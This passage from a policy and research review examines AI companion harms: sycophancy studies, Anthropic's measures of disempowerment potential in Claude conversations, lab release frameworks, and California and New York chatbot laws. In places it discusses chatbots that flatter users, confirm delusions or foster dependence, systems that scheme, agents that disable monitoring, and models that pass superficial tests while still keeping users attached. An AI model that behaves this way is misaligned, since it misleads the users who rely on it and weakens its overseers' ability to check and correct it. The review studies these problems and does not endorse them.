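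Some experiments suggest how people might start to withdraw from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies of people seeking advice on a personal problem. In one, participants discussed the problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with someone close to them would go. Another study followed people over time. As the title indicates, flattery made talking to other people seem harder and less rewarding. That could weaken friendships, but it falls far short of humans losing control of an economy.

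Jedlička objects that gradual disempowerment leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another and meet little opposition. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may change that. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger for the next few years than for a time when AI can do nearly all work.

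The role of companions is easier to doubt. The argument about workers and taxes would be just as strong if every companion app closed. A country where half the adults had an AI partner could still govern itself if those adults kept working and voting.

### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe on whether the exchange could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their actions. The researchers call this disempowerment *potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

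| What the conversation could do | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Replace moral judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Take over actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to Claude |

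About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those on software. In some, Claude wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for this and that Claude went along with it. Some users regretted sending the messages Claude had drafted, commonly saying "it wasn't me".

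Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Conversations with stronger attachment more often showed disempowerment potential and signs that the person had acted on it. This supports the idea that companionship and deferring to a chatbot's judgement go together. But attachment may not be the cause, because someone in crisis may be more likely both to become attached to a chatbot and to ask it what to do.

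In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed high when people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still thought it was true. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward some of the worst cases. Moderate and severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

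A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, suspected that false alarms alone could exceed the reported rate of severe cases. This is possible because the model's ratings counted as accurate if they fell within one level of a human's. More than 95% met that standard, but a moderate case rated as severe would meet it too. If the model rated one in six moderate cases of distorted belief as severe, those errors would account for the entire severe rate, even if no severe cases existed. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

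The study is also weak evidence for gradual disempowerment as a whole. Two of its four authors helped write the original argument, so it isn't an independent check. They suggest a connection through work: before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone, and if the people on those teams hand over their judgement, important work may stop reflecting human values. But the study counts losing a skill as harmful only if it affects someone's beliefs, values or ability to act on them. A programmer who leaves all the coding to Claude would not count as harmed by that standard, although Kulveit and colleagues' argument is largely about people becoming unnecessary at work. The study therefore measures the personal side of the argument much better than the economic side.

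### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept that chatbots flatter people and still treat companion harms as separate from larger AI risks. These harms don't require a capable system. Replika upset users in 2022 with a model that could barely hold a conversation by today's standards. They also don't require scheming, in which a system secretly works towards its own goal while appearing to cooperate. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, probably requires great capability and perhaps scheming too. Years of experience with clingy chatbots might teach developers little about such a system, or give them false confidence, because they would have learned to fix only the failures that users could see.

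The remedies differ as well. Age assurance keeps a 13-year-old out of sexual role-play, crisis referral directs a suicidal user to human help, and a break reminder may prompt someone to log off and sleep. None of these would stop an AI agent from disabling its monitoring software, and better monitoring of agents would not help a lonely person. Companion laws might make it easier to pass wider AI laws later, but that would be a political benefit, not evidence that companion harms and larger AI risks share a cause.

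This point is convincing for the most common safeguards, but not for all of them. A developer that learns to train chatbots on how users feel after six months, instead of on their ratings that day, is practising a method that more capable systems will need. Independent audits could also help with both companion harms and larger AI risks. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same prompts and checking whether the replies change.

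Finally, harm to many individuals need not add up to a catastrophe. Alcohol and gambling have ruined lives for centuries without threatening civilisation. Harm to companion users would lead to a permanent loss of human control only if something else also happened, such as AI making most workers unnecessary, and that would be dangerous even if nobody used AI companions.

Better evidence could strengthen either side:

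| Proposed connection | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals | Training that cures sycophancy in companions also reduces deception in much more capable models | The cure fails once a model can recognise a test |
| Persuasion | People are more easily persuaded by their own companion than by an unfamiliar chatbot with the same arguments | Both chatbots persuade them equally |
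| Resistance to shutdown | Attached users still oppose withdrawing a model after seeing good evidence that it is dangerous | They accept its withdrawal once they see the evidence |
| Gradual disempowerment | Over several years, people who take up companions vote less, join fewer groups and leave more decisions to AI than similar people | Their involvement in public life doesn't change, or they become more determined to limit AI |

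The persuasion experiment would be the easiest to run. A companion company could recruit willing users and randomly assign either their own companion or a stranger to argue that they should give part of their payment to a particular charity. Researchers would measure both donations and opinions, and could repeat the test with the same people after another year of use.

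## How laboratories, lawmakers and campaigners treat the two concerns

For now, AI companies and legislators mostly deal with companion harms and catastrophic risk separately. They have to act before researchers settle how closely the two are related. The large developers have one set of rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release and another for how it should treat a lonely user. California likewise has one law on catastrophic risk and others on companions.

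### Which harms can stop a release

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up the development of AI itself. If a model rates High in any of them, OpenAI must judge the safeguards sufficient before releasing it. In August 2026, OpenAI rated new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks. It separately tested how they handle mental health.

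The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companion chatbots could conceivably cause harm on that scale, since even a small rise in suicide risk among hundreds of millions of users could mean thousands of deaths. But OpenAI also requires that the harm happen instantly or be impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence builds over weeks or months, and the company can change the model in the meantime.

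The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 and left persuasion to its usage rules and its instructions for how models should behave, which also cover emotional dependence.

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance and said it would become part of the standard safety tests for new models. A language model grades ChatGPT's replies and passes those that don't break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI didn't measure whether fewer users became dependent on ChatGPT as a result.

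After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. However, it doesn't appear to have published what score for emotional reliance would block a launch. This makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI followed its own rules on emotional reliance than on weapons.

Google DeepMind comes closest to treating manipulation as a catastrophic risk. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. The company must then review whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model widely. A companion chatbot that makes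 users feel guilty about going to bed would fall far short of the threshold, even if it did this to millions of people.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concerns catastrophes. The company addresses companionship in its usage policy, which forbids sexually explicit content, and in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. In the constitution, Anthropic wrote that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and should care whether someone who relies on it has other sources of support. However, Anthropic hasn't set a level of emotional dependence at which it would hold back a model.

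The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers both concerns. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote this evidence review for governments. It lists loss of control as a malfunction and discusses companions among the risks to human autonomy. It notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle which risk governments should put first.

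### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI shelved a companion-like product in March 2026, and none of these thresholds played a part in the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the decision, relying largely on Financial Times reporting.

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, under a principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch this adult mode in December, delayed it to the first quarter of 2026, and then postponed it again without setting a new date.

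The problem was partly technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers struggled to make the models produce it reliably. When the engineers included sexual content in the training data, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

OpenAI also couldn't reliably tell who was an adult. It planned to estimate each user's age with software, which was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. If the same rate applied to teenagers, 100,000 out of every million could have opened explicit chats. OpenAI could lower that number by treating users whose age was uncertain as children, but then more adults would have to prove their age.

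OpenAI's outside advisers warned that users might form unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the feature had anything to do with the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for so little extra revenue when it already faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

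OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. It doesn't appear to have published results or announced a new launch date since.

The Next Web suggests that lawsuits, investors and internal dissent are starting to restrain OpenAI, but doubts that such pressure is reliable. The pressure probably works best on companies like OpenAI that sell to businesses and have a reputation to lose. xAI faced the same kind of criticism over Ani and had included sexual role-play from the start. Adults who wanted OpenAI's version can go to smaller apps, which may have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's decision was therefore sensible for the company but may have done little to reduce sexual role-play overall.

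### California's first law and a veto

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was an early attempt to regulate AI companions. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's commentary, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably covers some general-purpose assistants too.

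SB 243 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. For users they know to be minors, companies must also give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging the minor to have sex. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) notes that people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

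Late amendments weakened the bill. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they replaced outside audits with reports by the companies themselves and limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors. Some supporters stopped backing it as a result.

The California Legislature also passed *AB 1064* (2025), which would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, or of sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which he thought might amount to a ban on children using such products at all.

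He had a point, because almost any chatbot is capable of a terrible reply if enough people talk to it for long enough. A court might have read the phrase more leniently, but a cautious company would probably have excluded children rather than risk a strict reading. Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year.

### The laws of 2026

That bill became Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and most of it applies from July 2027.

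The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and praising the child excessively. Some of the rules match behaviour researchers have found in real apps, such as those against discouraging a child from taking breaks and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. A company that has taken reasonable measures doesn't break the law if its chatbot still writes something prohibited, which avoids the main problem with AB 1064.

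Children also get stricter settings, which only a parent can change. The chatbot can't send push notifications or draw on earlier conversations, with some exceptions on memory for those aged 16 and over. A child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only the older rules on disclosure and suicide apply to adults.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen kinds of companion feature for under-18s, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or a relationship with the child. LaCasse writes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to offer several ways of checking age, including one that doesn't need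 a government document, and delete the data afterwards. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

| Duty | SB 243 (California, 2025) | Adam's Law (California, 2026) | New York (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notice if users might think the chatbot is human | Repeated notices that children can understand | No pretending to children to be human |
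| Crisis protocol | Referral to a crisis service | If suicide or self-harm seems imminent, alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | No encouraging children to harm themselves |
| Limits for minors | Break reminders and measures against sexual content | Time limits, no memory or notifications by default, 14 restricted behaviours | 12 banned kinds of feature |
| Age assurance | None, since the rules covered only known minors | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child | Several methods, one without a government document |
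| Liability | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | Penalties of up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child, and private suits for actual harm | State suits for penalties, damages or shutdown of the chatbot |

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text is weaker because it lets a company connect the child directly to a helpline instead, so a parent who receives no alert can't assume that all is well.

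The wording of New York's ban is likely to cause disputes. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told Levy that some categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary conversation stops and banned behaviour begins. If a 15-year-old asks whether her short story is any good, a chatbot that says it loved the ending expresses both an opinion and an emotion. California's rule on praise, which depends on the context, is easier to apply here.

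JCOTS counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Ten of the new laws contained specific rules for minors. Colorado now requires any conversational AI service open to the public to estimate its users' ages.

A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for this reason. Their focus therefore doesn't imply that adults are safe. JCOTS found documented harm to both adults and minors, and little scientific evidence about minors in particular.

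Congress has done less than the states. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would go further than the state laws by banning AI companions for minors nationwide. It would also make companies verify users' ages. A year later, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Do these measures work?

Hardly anyone knows yet whether the available policies work. JCOTS calls them untested but still recommends legislation because it considers waiting riskier. It bases this partly on social media, where companies' voluntary promises achieved little and a lack of public data delayed action. That is a reasonable argument for requiring companies to share data, but it doesn't show that any particular limit on chatbots will help.

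Age checks have the longest record, mostly on other kinds of website. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, argues that they have failed wherever governments have tried them, because children lie about their age, borrow an adult's account or move to a worse site. When Britain began enforcing its Online Safety Act, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply. His conclusion is too strong, because the downloads show that many people wanted to avoid the checks, but not how many children gave up. A check that keeps out half of children could still be worth having.

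California will rely mainly on phones to establish users' ages. Eichen and Leong explain that operating systems must ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to each app. People won't have to show an identity document to every companion company, but a child using a parent's phone would presumably count as an adult. For chatbots on the web, the state's draft rules would allow facial analysis, identity documents and other methods, but simply asking users their age would not be enough.

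The two-hour daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots, but a teenager who reaches it can carry on with another company's app. It would still restrain someone who talks to a single character for seven hours a day, who may find it hard to switch because the new app wouldn't have the same character. It would do little about frequent short visits.

Turning off memory might also do less than legislators expect. Memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the participants were adults. Memory could also protect some children. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping memory, but a chatbot without any would treat a tenth mention of self-harm as the first.

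SB 243 should produce some data from July 2027, when companies start reporting to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they refer users to crisis services. These numbers will be hard to interpret, because referrals could increase if chatbots detect a larger share of the users in danger, if more users are in danger, or if companies show a hotline number more readily. Only a study that follows users could distinguish these explanations.

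### Can child safety help with larger risks?

People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether attention to child safety helps their cause. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that it could. Laws to protect children can require companies to test their models before release, submit to audits and publish their findings, and researchers who fear catastrophes want much the same. Protecting children is also popular with voters. In one poll the article cites, 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology industry.

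Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which must pass tests before it goes on sale. He thinks checking a product for any harm it might do would also help uncover dangers such as assistance with weapons. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, adds that adults are just as open to flattery and manipulation as children, so safer designs would help them too.

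California offers some support for this, because concern about children led to an audit requirement there that concern about catastrophes had not. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but as signed it didn't require independent audits. Adam's Law requires companies to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to have an outside auditor check their compliance by 2029 and every two years after that.

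The audits apply mostly to the companies that might also build dangerous models. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt, and SB 53 uses the same figure to define a large developer. Character.AI made $5.3 million in its best month, which would be only about $64 million over a year. The audits would therefore cover OpenAI but not Character.AI, the companion app in the best-known lawsuits. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prepare for larger risks or spare small companies the cost, but it makes less sense if the aim is to protect children from companions.

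The audits also check only whether a company has followed the rules on children, so an auditor could approve a chatbot without asking whether it would help someone make a virus. But companies will have to keep records, put senior staff in charge and get used to outsiders inspecting their work. A legislature could later extend these duties to other risks more easily than create them from nothing.

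Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was glad to see policymakers take child safety seriously, but feared a patchwork of laws that target different risks in different ways. He would prefer a federal requirement for companies to be open about their safety practices and have them audited, with the risks to children as one part of it. The new laws partly justify his worry, because companies will have to follow one list of forbidden behaviour in New York from January and a different one in California from July.

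However, when states try different rules, researchers can compare the results, and a mistake in one state doesn't affect the whole country. These advantages matter more for companion harms than for extinction risk, where Brundage's case for a national rule is stronger because a dangerous model in the least careful state would threaten everyone.

Leicht's objection concerns politics as well as effectiveness. He thinks companies favour narrow fixes for children because these remove the pressure for regulation. Once a company has an age check, it can blame any tragedy on the child who got around it, or on the parents. Meanwhile, legislators lose a good opportunity to address the larger question of how people can keep their independence when they talk every day to a very persuasive machine.

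He proposes that legislators set goals and license private regulators to work out how companies should meet them. He recommends this more for near-term harms than for long-term risks, partly because detailed rules about today's chatbots could soon be out of date. He also warns against superficial tests that a company can train its model to pass. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance could become such a test, since a model might learn to avoid forbidden phrases and still keep people attached. Private regulators would have a similar problem if they competed for customers by being lenient.

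California's experience counts partly against Leicht's fear that a narrow law will use up the political momentum. Within a year of passing SB 243, a modest law, the state passed a much more demanding one. But the second law's new duties are for children and do almost nothing for adults who talk to the same chatbots, which is roughly what Leicht predicted.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, wants a fairly narrow law. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, he recommends that large companies verify or estimate age, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls. He thinks lawsuits have already pushed OpenAI to do most of this, and that legislation should mainly bind companies that ignore the threat of lawsuits. That threat gives a rich company a strong reason to be careful but has less effect on one that is abroad or about to go bankrupt,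 so his argument depends on having the law as well.

Ball expects courts to strike down broader rules under the First Amendment, particularly those that restrict intellectual or emotional conversation. He also thinks any law will drive some children to less visible services. If parents stop ChatGPT from doing their son's homework, for example, he can get it done on a foreign website running a freely available model, which may have no safeguards and may show him advertisements. Ball concludes that governments should consider these children when weighing a law, not that they should do nothing.

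He is more concerned about AI agents than about companions. A teenager with a good coding agent could break into a school's network to read the exam answers, or into the smart devices in a classmate's home, and a law about flattery and romance wouldn't address either. Such break-ins would link child safety to catastrophic risk more directly than companionship does, because hacking is one of the capabilities that OpenAI tracks.

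### A ballot measure and its critics

In California, citizens and companies can put a proposed law directly to voters. Common Sense Media proposed one in October 2025 that would have banned some AI systems for children. OpenAI then proposed a rival measure. Senator Padilla's office complained that OpenAI's measure took its wording from SB 243, which Padilla wrote, and would have required a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature for further protections. According to CalMatters (2026), each proposal included a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail.

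The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The measure would have required age assurance and parental controls, and banned advertising aimed at children. Companies would also have had to prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

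Common Sense Media made concessions to reach this agreement. CalMatters reports that the joint measure no longer barred minors from chatbots capable of erotic conversation. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the measure also left out families' right to sue, and that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, would have preferred the legislature to act.

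Other campaigners objected to both the measure's contents and the method. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI in March to withdraw it. The coalition argued that the measure protected children too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue, and that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports another objection, that legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to change the measure, which would have been a serious drawback for rules about a technology that changes every few months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already contrasted OpenAI's original proposal with SB 53, which grew out of a report by independent experts and went through the legislature.

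The measure never reached voters. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the campaign, and by 26 March Common Sense Media was supporting new bills instead, according to its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). The Assembly Committee describes SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, as building on the abandoned measure. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August, and the Senate approved the final version 39–0 that day.

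The critics gained a lot by refusing the first offer. Families can sue under Adam's Law if a child suffers actual harm, and legislators can amend it like any other statute. But the bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The July version required annual audits, gave approved researchers access to anonymised audit data, and allowed punitive damages. The final law includes none of these provisions. Losing the researchers' access is particularly unfortunate, because they could have used the data to study whether the law's safeguards work.

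OpenAI also tried to influence the bill near the end. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to the governor the week before the vote. On the Friday of that week, legislators narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Nobody has shown that Altman's effort led to the change, and a person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom had spoken directly.

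The episode supports Transformer's view that pressure over children can produce audits, and Leicht's view that companies will try to shape the result. It also shows that campaigners have options besides accepting a company's offer or getting nothing, at least where a state legislature is willing to act. They might have had a harder time in Congress.

### Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

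Critics of existential risk research often make the opposite complaint, that frightening people about extinction distracts them from the damage AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, headlines about its present effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or headlines about its benefits. Participants then reported how worried they were about various risks.

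Participants who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they heard about last.

The experiments are less informative about institutions. Charities and legislators must divide limited money and time between causes, whereas a person can more easily worry about two things at once. The participants also read only a few headlines, while critics are usually complaining about years of speeches and news coverage. The experiments didn't focus on AI companions, so they can't show whether people who fear extinction take a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot less seriously.

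They also did not test Leicht's concern that a focus on children might leave the larger dangers neglected. California has shown little sign of such a trade-off so far. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within about two weeks of each other in 2025. Levy reports that states are still working on bills to restrain companion chatbots and on others to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe.
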